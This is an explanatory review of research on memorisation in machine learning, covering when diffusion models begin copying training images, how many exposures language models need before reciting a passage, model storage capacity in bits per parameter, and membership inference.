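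The training examples come from a Gaussian distribution with the same variance in every direction. With a variance of 1, the population score in this set-up is simply −x, a pull towards the centre. When the network has more hidden units than there are examples and dimensions together, its H modes fall into three groups. Leaving out constant factors, they are:

| Group | Number of modes | Size of eigenvalues | Time to fit |
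|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | d | H/d | independent of n |
| Example-specific | n | H/n | proportional to n |
| Inactive | H − n − d | constant | no effect on either loss |

For example, with 100 dimensions, 6,400 hidden units and 400 examples, there are 100 shared modes, 400 example-specific ones and 5,900 inactive ones. With 3,200 examples, the 100 shared modes are as fast as before, but there are now 3,200 example-specific modes, and on average they are about an eighth as fast as the 400 were.

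This happens because of what the hidden units compute. In high dimensions, their values behave like a linear function of x plus a remainder that resembles random noise. The linear part depends on only d coordinates, and all the examples help to fit it. Part of the remainder is the same for every noisy version of one example but differs between examples, so it identifies each example like a fingerprint. Each fingerprint enters the loss with weight 1/n, as each photograph's brightness did.

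Between the two fitting times, the network has learned the shared modes and hardly any of the example-specific ones. Bonnaire and colleagues showed that the training and held-out losses are practically equal during this period when n is much larger than d. In their simulations, the remaining error in the learned score roughly halved when n quadrupled. Later the network fits the example-specific modes, and the training loss falls further while the held-out loss rises. In simulations with 400 to 3,200 examples, the two losses separated at the time predicted from the slowest example-specific mode.

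The same calculation gives this network a critical dataset size of n = H. Above it, the network has too few hidden units to give every example its own mode, so it can no longer memorise the training set, although a small loss gap remains. The fitting time is proportional to n only when n is much smaller than H.

This analysis assumes that the numbers of examples, dimensions and hidden units are all very large, that the trained weights start at zero, and that the network learns a single noise level in tiny steps. It also keeps the first layer fixed, whereas real networks change theirs during training. The most serious simplification may be the Gaussian data, which has no eyes, edges or other structure, so the only thing to learn about the population is its variance. The analysis explains why the onset of copying should be proportional to n, but not why the factor was about 300 for greyscale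 faces.

### Narrow fields around each training point

The second analysis does not require Gaussian data. In *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart study kernel regression, in which correcting one prediction also changes the predictions for similar inputs. A function called the kernel determines how far each correction spreads, and here the kernel depends only on the distance between two inputs. Kernel regression also describes very wide neural networks whose weights barely change during training.

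They divide the empirical score into the population score and a remainder, which depends on the particular examples in the training set. At low noise, the clouds of noisy versions around different examples hardly overlap. Near training example xᵢ, the empirical score is then almost exactly

−(x − xᵢ)/σ²,

a field of arrows that all point at xᵢ. At a distance σ from the example the arrows have length 1/σ, so the field becomes stronger and narrower as the noise falls. The population score is nearly constant over such a small region, so almost all of this inward pull belongs to the remainder. To copy the example, a model must learn the pull.

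To find out how fast a kernel method can learn it, the team constructed test functions they call scorelets. A scorelet has the same shape as one component of the field: it is positive on one side of a training example, negative on the other, and zero beyond a distance of about σ. Its typical eigenvalue is

λ ≈ C σ^ν / n,

where C is a constant and ν describes how quickly the kernel falls off at short distances.

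The factor 1/n appears because only one noisy input in n comes from the cloud around xᵢ. The factor σ^ν comes from the shape of the scorelet. The model has to change its predictions in opposite directions at two points only about σ apart, but each change spreads to the other point and nearly cancels the change there. This leaves only the small difference in the kernel over that distance, which is proportional to σ^ν.

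The time needed to fit the inward pull is therefore at least about n/σ^ν. Doubling the dataset doubles this minimum. Halving the noise level doubles it for a kernel with ν = 1, which corresponds to wide networks with a common type of hidden unit, and quadruples it for the random-feature kernel, which has ν = 2. The eigenvalues that matter for the population score settle at fixed values as n grows, so the time needed to learn that score stays the same.

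This result is a fairly loose lower bound. A scorelet is usually a mixture of several modes, and its typical eigenvalue is the weighted average of their eigenvalues. The bound applies to the slowest mode in the mixture, so a model could learn some of the inward pull sooner. The argument also assumes that the noise is far smaller than the distance between training examples. In *The two clocks and the innovation window*, the training and held-out losses of a diffusion model separated at noise levels from 0.2 to 2, when the nearest valid examples were only 2.8 apart. At the upper end of that range the clouds overlap, and the argument no longer strictly applies.

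Experiments suggest that the proportionality holds beyond the cases covered by the proof. Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart trained networks with one layer of 8,192 hidden units on Gaussian points in 64 dimensions. The onset time grew in proportion to n, and at fixed n it grew as 1/σ, as the kernel argument predicts for these networks. Both relations also held when they initialised the networks so that the first layer could change substantially, a case neither analysis covers. This last result is the most reassuring, because practical diffusion models also learn their own features.

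### Steps or presentations?

A simpler explanation to rule out is that a model copies a photograph once it has trained on it a fixed number of times, and a larger dataset delays copying only because reaching that number takes longer. The results for greyscale faces seem to fit this explanation. With batches of 512, copying began after the model had trained on each face about 154,000 times, whatever the size of the dataset.

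At a fixed batch size of 512, the number of times each example is presented is 512 times τ/n. If one of these two quantities is the same for all datasets, the other must be too, whatever causes the delay in copying. Only a change of batch size can separate them.

Bonnaire and colleagues made that change in their runs with full batches (the whole dataset at every step), which covered 128 to 512 faces. If the number of presentations decided when copying began, all these models should have started at the same step, but the onset still grew in proportion to n. Using the factor of 300 throughout, the numbers are:

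| Faces | Batch size | Steps before copying | Presentations per face |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 128 | 38,000 | 38,000 |
| 256 | 256 | 77,000 | 77,000 |
| 512 | 512 | 154,000 | 154,000 |
| 4,096 | 512 | 1.2 million | 154,000 |

A face in the largest full-batch dataset thus needed about four times as many presentations before copying began as a face in the smallest. A fourfold range of n is narrow, but the team also used full batches in simpler experiments on two Gaussian clusters. In those experiments, the onset of copying grew in proportion to n from 256 to 4,096 examples, so the number of presentations needed rose about sixteenfold.

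*Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* includes the converse test, which keeps the dataset at 128 examples and changes the batch size. Memorisation began at about the same step with batches of 8 as with full batches, even though the model with batches of 8 had trained on each example only a sixteenth as often by then. Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart conclude that the number of training steps controls memorisation, rather than the number of times the model trains on each example. However, this test used only small networks at one noise level, and Marion and Wu found that larger batches made copying start earlier in standard diffusion models on CIFAR-10.

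The brightness example shows why batch size might make so little difference. In a batch of B, each example supplies 1/B of the update, and it appears in a fraction B/n of the steps. Its average contribution per step is

(B/n) × (1/B) = 1/n,

whatever the batch size. With 1,000 photographs and batches of 100, a photograph supplies 1% of every tenth update. With full batches it supplies 0.1% of every update. Larger batches give it more presentations, but each presentation counts for less.

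Repetition matters in the sense that a model cannot memorise an example it never trains on, and every presentation contributes something. But the amount each presentation contributes varies, and counting presentations is misleading unless one also divides by the batch size, which gives τ/n again. Bonnaire and colleagues attribute the delay to a change in the shape of the loss, not to repetition. In the brightness example, both explanations describe the same fact, since the loss curves less steeply along qᵢ because photograph i makes up only 1/n of the average.

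The calculation assumes small steps and a constant learning rate. Developers often raise the learning rate along with the batch size, which makes each step change the model more and should make copying start earlier. The random differences between small batches may also affect what a model learns, but the calculation omits them because it uses an average contribution. Either factor could explain part of the batch-size effect that Marion and Wu measured.

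*The two clocks and the innovation window* seems to contradict this. Wang, Finn and Liu suggest that the number of gradient updates per example determines memorisation, which begins after around 10,000 presentations of each example in their diffusion models. Their evidence is that the memorisation curves for different dataset sizes coincide when plotted against presentations per example. But all their main diffusion runs used a batch size of 256, so 10,000 presentations per example are equivalent to 39n steps, and the curves would coincide equally well when plotted against τ/n.

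The measurements are therefore consistent, and only their interpretations conflict. At a fixed batch size, the "updates per example" rule is correct and equivalent to the linear law. But those runs cannot show that less frequent repetition causes the delay, and the full-batch experiments are evidence against that explanation. Even at a fixed batch size, the number of times each example was presented before memorisation began was not quite constant. The team's fit, τ_mem ≈ 35n^1.14, implies about 24,000 presentations per example for a dataset of 1,024 examples and 29,000 for one of 4,096.

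The distinction matters when planning training in epochs. Suppose two models each train for 500 epochs on the same 10,000 images, one with batches of 100 and the other with batches of 1,000. Both train on each image 500 times, but the first takes 50,000 steps (5n) and the second takes 5,000 (0.5n). At equal learning rates, the first is much closer to copying.

Repeating an image within the dataset has a different effect from making more passes over the whole dataset. If a photograph occurs ten times in a dataset of n images, it supplies 10/n of the loss, and in the brightness example the model learns its individual difference about ten times as fast.

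### Image classifiers need fewer presentations, not more

Classifiers show a different pattern. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained networks on 3,125 to 50,000 CIFAR-10 images and counted how many times they had to present each image before a network labelled 95% of the set correctly. They did this with the true labels, with random labels, and with the images replaced by random pixels. In the last two cases the network can succeed only by memorising.

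With batches of 108, the number of presentations fell as the dataset grew, and the formula a + b/n described it well. The constant b was between 72,000 and 78,000 in all three cases, while a was 10.3 for true labels, 34.7 for random labels and 29.4 for random pixels. Taking b as 75,000 gives:

| Images | Presentations, true labels | Presentations, random labels | Steps, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
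| 3,125 | 34 | 59 | 1,700 |
| 12,500 | 16 | 41 | 4,700 |
| 50,000 | 12 | 36 | 16,800 |

The fall in the number of presentations is easy to understand for true labels, since every extra picture of a dog helps the network recognise the others. It is surprising for random labels, because one photograph's label reveals nothing about the next one's. The number also fell when the images were random pixels, which lack the edges and textures that natural photographs share, so the fall cannot be due only to such features making photographs easier to tell apart.

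Attri and Guth conclude that networks do not memorise examples independently of one another, though they have not identified the mechanism. Converting presentations into steps makes the result look less strange. Multiplying a + b/n by n/108 gives

steps = (an + b)/108,

a straight line in n that starts at about 700 steps instead of zero. For random labels, sixteen times as many images took ten times as many steps. So a larger dataset delays memorisation in classifiers too, just less than proportionally. One possible reading is that every network needs about 700 steps to get going, whatever it has to learn, and that a larger dataset spreads this fixed cost over more images. The nearly equal values of b in the three cases fit that reading, but they do not prove it.

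The team also tried raising the batch size and learning rate in proportion to n. Networks with true or random labels still needed fewer presentations on larger datasets. The advantage disappeared with random pixels, and networks trained on 12,500 or more images failed to memorise them all within 100 epochs. The team ran each combination of settings only once, and training on random pixels was sometimes unstable, so these failures may be partly due to chance.

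Classifiers and diffusion models also differ in what they have to store and in what the experiments timed. A classifier has to store only one of ten labels for each image, and Attri and Guth measured how long it took to memorise nearly all of them. A diffusion model must recover thousands of pixel values from many noisy versions of each image, and the diffusion experiments timed only the first copies or the first gap between the losses. A fixed start-up period of 700 steps would be too short to notice in those experiments, where copying began after tens of thousands of steps or more.

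## How many times must a language model see a text before it can recite it?

A large language model goes through its corpus about once, so it trains on most passages only once but on a few heavily duplicated ones hundreds of times. In experiments, models with 1 to 8 billion parameters usually needed dozens of exposures to a passage before they could recite it at length. One exposure was almost never enough unless the passage was already predictable. Larger models need fewer exposures, and models need more when the corpus contains more other text or when the exposures come early in training.

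### Three relations from 2022

Carlini and colleagues made the first large measurement of how the number of copies of a text in the training data affects whether it can be extracted from a model. They tested four GPT-Neo models, with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, on the Pile, the 825-gigabyte text collection the models had trained on. Because a random sample would contain hardly any text with hundreds of copies, they drew 1,000 sequences from each narrow band of duplicate counts, up to about 900 copies.

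The share of sequences that could be extracted rose with the logarithm of model size, prompt length and duplicate count. A tenfold increase in parameters added 19 percentage points. For the largest model, each doubling of the prompt length added about 10 points. Text with few copies was rarely extractable, but the 2.7-billion-parameter model completed 53.6% of sequences with 100 copies when given 150-token prompts. The gains were much smaller for ordinary text. In a random sample of the Pile, the largest model completed 7% of sequences and the smallest 4% when given 950-token prompts.

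The team then repeated the analysis on other models. The effect of model size held up everywhere, but the effect of copies did not:

- T5, a model that fills in deleted words, completed only 3.5% of sequences with 100 copies at 3 billion parameters. It also did better on text with 138 to 158 copies than on text with 159 to 196, because most of the former was blank space.
- For models trained on a corpus from which developers had removed duplicates, the extractable share of text that originally had fewer than 35 copies fell from 3.6% to 1.2%. For text with more than about 100 copies the cleaning made no difference, probably because it had missed near-duplicates.
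- OPT, a family trained on a cleaned collection that overlaps with the Pile, recited far less of it. Even the version with 66 billion parameters completed a smaller share than the smallest GPT-Neo.

The effect of repetition is hard to measure partly because the most-copied text on the web is often software licences and code, which may be easier to predict anyway. Experiments that insert texts at random avoid this problem.

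### Does one exposure ever suffice?

Some texts that models recite seem to occur only once in the training data. Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, examined such cases in Pythia with 6.9 billion parameters. Of the memorised sequences in their sample, 94% occurred at least once in every 5 million training examples. They read through the remaining 6% and found four kinds of text:

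| Kind of text | Share | How the model can produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Template | 54% | The wording is standard, and the prompt usually supplies the parts that vary |
| Variant | 21% | Other copies differ in spacing, punctuation or wording, so an exact search misses them |
| Pattern | 17% | The text continues a number sequence or repeats itself |
| Combination | 8% | The prompt shows how to combine common phrases |

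So either the model had trained on the text more times than were counted, or it had not memorised the text at all. In the second case, a checkpoint saved before the model trained on the text could already produce it.

Huang and colleagues also tested the effect of a single exposure. They took Pythia models partway through training, put a new 256-token passage into one batch and trained for 200 more steps. With batches of 128 sequences, the 6.9-billion-parameter model could afterwards reproduce at most about 12 tokens in a row, or 5 if the passage's tokens had been shuffled. The 12-token figure fell with larger batches, and Pythia's actual training used batches of 1,024. The test covered only 16 passages. It also started with a freshly reset optimiser, which gives the first batches unusually large influence, so a single exposure probably has less effect in normal training.

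A single exposure to a text still leaves a trace in the model. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated the last 50 billion tokens of training of OLMo 2 1B, whose developers publish the order of its training data. They matched 7,814 pairs of documents on source, length and difficulty, then chose one document from each pair at random to insert. They compared this run with the official one, which used the same data in the same order without the insertions.

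After the model saw a new document once, the document's average log-probability per token rose by 0.0221 more than that of its held-out partner. For a 50-token passage, this difference multiplies the probability by about 3. If the model previously had a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of producing the passage, it now has a chance of about 3 in 10²⁰.

### How exposures add up

Banaei and colleagues inserted some scientific papers up to 32 times. The gain in log-probability was almost exactly proportional to the number of exposures, which means that the probability itself grew exponentially:

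| Exposures | Gain in log-probability per token | Probability of a 50-token passage multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.023 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.040 | 7 |
| 4 | 0.080 | 55 |
| 8 | 0.159 | 2,900 |
| 16 | 0.328 | 13 million |
| 32 | 0.726 | 6 × 10¹⁵ |

Even the last factor may not be enough for recitation. Suppose a passage starts with an average loss of 2 per token, so the model gives each correct token a probability of about 0.14. The probability of all 50 tokens is then about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, and 32 exposures raise it only to about 2 × 10⁻²⁸. To reach the usual extraction threshold of 0.001, the loss must fall to 0.14 per token. If each exposure lowers the loss by 0.023, that takes about 80 exposures. This figure is rough because nobody knows whether the loss keeps falling at the same rate after 32 exposures. A more predictable passage would need far fewer. Texts also differ in how predictable they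 are at first, which may explain why the extractable share of a collection rises gradually even though each passage crosses the threshold quite suddenly.

In Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, the counts at which recitation began were in the same range. The team trained models on 83 billion tokens of web text and old books, with excerpts of 8,192 tokens that appeared between 1 and 128 times. There were 500 excerpts for each number of exposures. Given the first 50 tokens of an excerpt, the models recited the following lengths without a single error:

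| Exposures | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | none | none | 50 tokens (2 excerpts) |
| 16 | 50 tokens (1) | 500 tokens (4) | 5,000 tokens (2) |
| 32 | 3,000 tokens (1) | 7,000 tokens (1) | 8,000 tokens (46) |
| 64 | 5,000 tokens (1) | 7,000 tokens (3) | 8,000 tokens (131) |
| 128 | 7,000 tokens (1) | 8,000 tokens (3) | 8,000 tokens (248) |

Each cell shows the length of the longest perfect recitation and the number of excerpts recited to that length. With fewer than 8 exposures, no model recited even 50 tokens. After 128 exposures, the largest model recited 8,000 tokens, roughly the length of a long magazine article, from each of about half its excerpts.

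Those results depend on prompting with the beginning of an excerpt. When the prompt started even 64 tokens into the excerpt, the models recited much less, and longer prompts made up only part of the difference. When the prompt came from the beginning, the smaller models recited less with longer prompts. The benefit of longer prompts that Carlini and colleagues measured therefore depends on where in the training text the prompt starts.

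Xu and colleagues then replaced the first 4,000 tokens of each excerpt with text from other books. After 128 exposures, the 8-billion-parameter model's continuations of the remaining part were no more similar to the original than unrelated text. Yet the average probability it gave each correct token had risen from about 0.01 after one exposure to about 0.28. The repeated text had changed the weights, but not enough for the model to recite it.

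### Hubble: random insertion at two corpus sizes

The most complete experiment on repetition is in *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025). They trained eight models, one for every combination of 1 or 8 billion parameters, 100 or 500 billion training tokens, and a corpus with or without inserted texts. The inserted texts included passages from books and Wikipedia, biographies, court cases, chat logs and test questions. The team removed matching documents from the corpus, then randomly assigned each text to be inserted 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. The texts inserted 0 times served as controls. The insertions made up 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger one.

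The number of copies needed to detect memorisation depended on the test. In models trained on 100 billion tokens, one copy raised accuracy on three of the sets of test questions, where the model has to give a short answer or prefer the correct one. With four copies of a Wikipedia passage, the larger model's loss was measurably lower than on the controls, but it was no better at exact recitation until there were 16 copies. At 16 copies, this model could also fill in a missing personal detail almost every time if the prompt contained the rest of the biography, but it did much worse when the prompt gave only the person's name.

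The larger model memorised more than the smaller one at the same duplicate count. Wei and colleagues trained three further models, each on data with only one category of inserted text. These behaved like the main model, so the many insertions had not noticeably interfered with one another.

Enlarging the corpus had the opposite effect, which Wei and colleagues call dilution. On nearly every test, as the number of duplicates grew, memorisation rose more slowly in the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens than in the one trained on 100 billion.

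### Why dilution is not the same as fewer exposures

Deleting half the copies of a text halves the number of times the model trains on it, whereas diluting the copies with other text only spaces them further apart. A passage with 256 copies still comes up 256 times, but on average once every 2 billion tokens instead of once every 390 million.

The brightness example, in which a model had a separate parameter for each photograph, would not predict any such effect. A text with c copies among n examples supplies c/n of the loss. One pass through the data takes n/B steps, where B is the batch size, so over the whole pass the text contributes

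(c/n) × (n/B) = c/B,

which does not depend on n. A larger corpus makes the text's share of the loss smaller but lasts proportionally longer, and the two effects cancel.

But in that example, training on one photograph never changes what the model has stored about another. In a real network, all the examples share the same parameters, so updates from other text can undo what the model learned from an earlier copy, and longer gaps between copies leave more time for this. Forgetting between exposures is therefore the most likely cause of dilution, though the two runs may also have differed in how the learning rate fell over time.

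The Hubble model with the larger corpus memorised less, but better language skills are unlikely to be the cause. Huang and colleagues inserted the same new passages at three points in Pythia's training and found that later checkpoints memorised longer stretches of them, so a model that has trained on more text should memorise more easily.

Wei and colleagues state that a text's frequency relative to the size of the corpus determines how well a model memorises it. They did not test this exactly, because they increased duplicate counts by factors of four but the corpus size by a factor of five, so no text had the same relative frequency in both corpora. The closest match is 64 copies in the smaller corpus and 256 in the larger, where the relative frequency is 20% lower.

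### Forgetting between exposures

To test whether timing matters, Wei and colleagues trained six more models with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. Two received all the inserted texts in either the first or the second half of training, and four received them in a single quarter. The model that received them in the first quarter had memorised none of them by the end, although its earlier checkpoints show that it had learned them. The model that received them in the last quarter memorised more of them than a model that received the copies spread over the whole run.

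The difference between those two runs must come from when the copies appeared. Putting the copies into one quarter also shortens the gaps between them, which could by itself make them easier to memorise, but the gaps were just as short in the first quarter, where no memorisation lasted.

Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, found a similar pattern in Pythia without inserting anything. They compared how a model's predictions changed on a training batch and on held-out text:

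memorisation = change on the batch since just before training on it − change on held-out text over the same period.

For example, if the log-probability per token rises by 0.10 on the batch and by 0.06 on held-out text, 0.06 of the batch's rise comes from general improvement and 0.04 from training on that batch. The method requires only that both log-probabilities would have risen equally if the model had not trained on the batch.

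The immediate effect of a batch was largest early in training and followed the learning rate, which Pythia's developers lowered over time. The effect then faded for about 25,000 steps before levelling off. By the end of the first pass through the data, many batches had left no statistically detectable trace, and the most recent ones had left the largest. Larger models retained more, while the smallest, with 70 million parameters, retained nothing detectable. Lesci and colleagues suggest that a high learning rate makes a model memorise more from each update but also forget more of what it learned before. An earlier study of Pythia had found no effect of position in the training order, a result Lesci and colleagues attribute to that study's different measures and statistics.

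Banaei and colleagues could follow the process more closely because they had saved a checkpoint every 1,000 updates and knew when each document had appeared. The gain was zero until the model trained on the document, then rose sharply and faded. On average, 68% of the measured peak remained after 1,000 to 2,000 updates, 39% after 4,000 to 6,000 and 19% after 12,000 to 16,000. The true decline is larger, because the first checkpoint came an average of about 500 updates after the document and missed the actual peak.

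Yet the timing of insertion had almost no effect on the gain that remained in the finished model. Documents inserted in the first 4,000 updates had an average peak gain of 0.084 per token, of which 21% survived. Those inserted after update 20,000 had an average peak of only 0.022, but 82% of it survived. In both cases, about 0.018 per token remained at the end of training. The learning rate fell steadily to zero in this run, so the model learned less from late documents but also forgot less of what it had learned from them.

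This complicates the advice from both Wei and colleagues and Lesci and colleagues to put sensitive text early in training. Doing so worked in Hubble but would have made little difference in the last stage of OLMo's training. Whether it works probably depends on the learning-rate schedule and on how much training follows the text.

In Pythia, Eichin and colleagues found that updates from other data work against the memorisation of texts with more than five copies but hardly affect rarer memorised texts. This may be how a few rare texts stay memorised without repetition.

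Traces of the training order can last a long time. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) compare language models to a palimpsest, a parchment on which older writing is faintly visible under the new. They found that Pythia and OLMo models tend to assign higher probabilities to texts from later in training. The correlation is only between 0.001 and 0.1, too weak to reveal anything about a single text, but it is clear when measured over up to a million short sequences. They could still detect the order of one OLMo model's first pass through its data after another 544 billion tokens of training. Their test also gave strong evidence that a widely used version of Pythia, published as trained on data without duplicates, had been trained on the version with duplicates.

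### Larger batches and more recitation

Xu and colleagues trained their 1-billion-parameter model with batch sizes from 0.5 to 2 million tokens, keeping the total number of tokens and the number of copies of each excerpt the same. Larger batches led to more recitation, mainly of excerpts with more than 32 exposures. The largest difference was 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures how much of the true continuation appears in the output in the right order.

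According to the formula c/B, larger batches should have reduced memorisation, as they did when Huang and colleagues inserted a passage once. One possible explanation is that larger batches mean fewer updates between exposures, so less is overwritten. This would matter more for texts seen many times than for a passage tested soon after it was seen once. Marion and Wu found an effect in the same direction in diffusion models, but neither result establishes the cause.

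### Repeating a text in pieces

The number of exposures needed also depends on what the model has to predict. Fill-in-the-middle training, used for models that complete code, splits a passage into three parts and moves the middle one to the end. The model then predicts the middle from the text on both sides.

von Arx and Dieudonné (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining*, trained two models with 3 billion parameters on the same 103 billion tokens, one in the ordinary left-to-right order and the other partly with this method. Both trained on book excerpts between 1 and 128 times and scored almost the same on standard tests of ability. The team then gave each model 100 tokens from a random place in an excerpt and calculated its probability of producing the next 32.

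Of about 337,000 passages, 3,279 reached a probability of 0.001 in the left-to-right model and 2,230 in the fill-in-the-middle model. Both are less than 1%, partly because text is harder to continue from a random place than from the start of an excerpt. Extraction from the left-to-right model rose quickly at first and then levelled off, roughly following the logarithm of the number of exposures. Extraction from the fill-in-the-middle model started lower but rose roughly linearly, and by 128 exposures it was higher. For longer continuations, the fill-in-the-middle model needed more exposures to catch up.

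This is probably because the cuts fell in different places each time. The left-to-right model was trained on the same task at every exposure, while the other model was trained on many versions of it. As a result, the other model was better at recovering parts of a passage but worse at giving a high probability to long exact continuations. The experiment stopped at 128 exposures, so it is unknown whether the straight line continues beyond that.

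### Fine-tuning on a text once

After the main training, developers often fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a smaller, specialised collection of text. In *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026) fine-tuned models on a million 128-token sequences in a single pass. They tested whether the models produced exact 50-token continuations, and excluded any sequence that the model could already recite before fine-tuning.

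The share of sequences that the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model memorised ranged from 0.015% for general web text to 4.6% for emails from the energy company Enron. Borkar and colleagues attribute memorisation of emails and chat logs largely to duplicates and standard wording, so the higher figures do not show that one exposure is enough. Huang and colleagues gave a similar explanation for the apparent cases in Pythia.

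Before fine-tuning a model, Borkar and colleagues could also predict which sequences it would memorise. For each sequence, they measured how far a file-compression program could shrink it, how well the original model already predicted it, and how much a single trial update on it lowered the loss. They trained a classifier on these measurements and the results of one fine-tuning run. Even with duplicates removed, the classifier ranked a memorised sequence above an unmemorised one at least 90% of the time on all six collections they tried with Pythia.

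On a new sample of web text, the 1% of sequences that the classifier ranked highest included 95% of those the model went on to memorise. On chat logs, the top 1% included only 7%, partly because memorised sequences were so common there. The hardest sequences to predict were those whose loss started high and fell slowly.

Predicting which texts a model will memorise during its main training is harder. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, note that a model's own intermediate checkpoints predict this better than smaller finished models do. Average rates of memorisation are more regular. Borkar and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and found that, after a single pass, the share of sequences memorised grew as p^0.39 to p^0.83, depending on the data, where p is the number of parameters. A model ten times as large therefore memorised between 2.5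 and 7 times as many sequences.

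## How much can a language model store, and what happens when the data exceed it?

Larger language models memorise more, but every model has a limit. In experiments, the limit for models built like GPT-2 was about 3.6 bits per parameter, so a model with 8 billion parameters can store about 3.6 gigabytes. Its training text may contain over a thousand times as much information. Once the data exceed the limit, the model stores less about the average text and predicts new text better, but it can still store some texts completely.

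### Counting memorised information in bits

To separate stored text from text that a model could have predicted anyway, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, treat models as compression programs. If a model gives a text probability P, the best code based on its predictions takes −log₂ P bits, so better predictions make a shorter file. Unintended memorisation is the number of bits the trained model saves compared with a reference model, which represents the general distribution of text:

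unintended memorisation of x = log₂ P_trained(x) − log₂ P_reference(x).

If the reference model predicts the text better, the value counts as zero.

If the reference model gives each correct token in a 50-token email a probability of 1/16, encoding the email takes 4 bits per token, or 200 bits in total. If the trained model gives each one a probability of 1/2, encoding takes 50 bits. The trained model's unintended memorisation of the email is then 150 bits, three-quarters of the total, yet random sampling from the model would reproduce the whole email only about once in 10¹⁵ attempts. For a list that counts from 1 to 50, both models might give each correct token a probability of about 0.99, so encoding takes less than one bit with either. The trained model can reproduce the list, but its unintended memorisation of it is close to zero.

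The result depends on the reference model. A weaker one that gave each token of the email a probability of 1/32 would raise the figure from 150 bits to 200. For real text, Morris and colleagues used a large model trained on the full collection, which is a reasonable but imperfect substitute for the true distribution.

### Filling a model with random strings

Random strings remove the need for a trained reference model. Morris and colleagues drew each token with equal probability from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carries 11 bits and a string of 64 tokens carries 704 bits. Nothing in one string helps to predict another, and no reference model can encode a string in fewer than 704 bits on average. If a trained model needs fewer bits to encode the strings it was trained on, the difference must come from what it has stored about them.

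They trained GPT-style networks on more and more strings. The total number of stored bits rose with the dataset and then levelled off, at a height proportional to the number of parameters. They call this plateau the model's capacity. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with a million parameters would behave roughly like this:

| Strings | Information in the data | Stored in total | Stored per string |
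|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.7 million bits | 0.7 million bits | 704 bits |
| 5,000 | 3.5 million | 3.5 million | 704 |
| 50,000 | 35 million | 3.6 million | 72 |
| 500,000 | 352 million | 3.6 million | 7 |

Across networks of different depths and widths, capacity averaged 3.51 bits per parameter with 16-bit numbers and 3.83 with 32-bit numbers. Doubling the precision added only 9% to capacity, so most of the extra bits do not store training data.

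The measured plateau has not been proven to be the maximum. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, object that Morris and colleagues kept the number of steps and the batch size fixed, so models given more strings trained on each one fewer times. They also think more thorough tuning of the training settings would have raised the result.

### Real text beyond the limit

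Morris and colleagues found that, with real text, unintended memorisation rose until the model reached its capacity. As the dataset kept growing, unintended memorisation fell and the model's predictions of new text improved.

When space is short, a model can lower its loss more by learning shared patterns than by memorising individual texts, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a grammatical rule takes 1,000 bits to store and saves one bit on each of 10,000 texts. Learning it lowers the total loss by 10,000 bits, whereas using the same space to store a single email lowers it by at most 1,000. A model with plenty of space can store both, but a full model that learns the rule can't also keep the email.

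More data can make a model worse. As the dataset grew, held-out loss fell, rose to a peak near the model's capacity, and fell again once the data exceeded it. Researchers call this pattern double descent. Morris and colleagues attribute the second fall to the model having to share information between texts once it can no longer store them separately. Diffusion models also stop copying above a critical dataset size, and some of them produce blurred images near the transition.

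The 2025 preprint of *How much can language models memorize?* said that "grokking" begins when a model's capacity fills. Grokking usually means that a model fits its training set and only much later in training starts to do well on new examples. The version published in 2026 drops the word from its abstract. That seems right, since the experiment compares datasets of different sizes, not different moments in training.

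A model with enough capacity to memorise its training data may not do so. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on division in modular arithmetic. The smaller ones learned the general rule without first memorising the training answers, even when their estimated capacity exceeded the information in those answers. Learning the rule took them less time than memorising an equal amount of random data.

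Models trained on more text than they can hold memorise some texts more strongly than others. In one such model, trained by Morris and colleagues, the most strongly memorised sequences were mostly in languages that were rare in the training data, such as Japanese. This makes sense, because the patterns shared across English texts do little to help predict these sequences.

### Can anyone tell which texts were in the training set?

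If a model stores less about each text as the dataset grows, membership inference (guessing whether a text was in the training set) should become harder. Morris and colleagues tested this with the simplest method, which uses only the model's loss on each text. They scored the guesses with F1, which combines the share of training texts identified with the share of those identifications that are correct. With equal numbers of training and held-out texts, random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect guessing scores 1.

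Writing t for the number of training tokens per parameter, their fitted law is approximately

F1 = ½ [1 + 1.34 / (1 + e^(0.53t − 1.13))].

The preprint prints the ratio of capacity to data upside down, which would make membership easier to detect in larger datasets. The form above matches the predictions that the team went on to test:

| Tokens per parameter | Predicted F1 |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.95 |
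| 3.2 | 0.75 |
| 7 | 0.55 |
| 20 | 0.50 |

They fitted the law to small models and checked the first three rows on models with 125 million and 1.5 billion parameters. The predictions were generally accurate, but least so around 0.75, where the curve is steepest. Modern language models usually train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, so the law predicts that this method can do no better than chance on their average training text.

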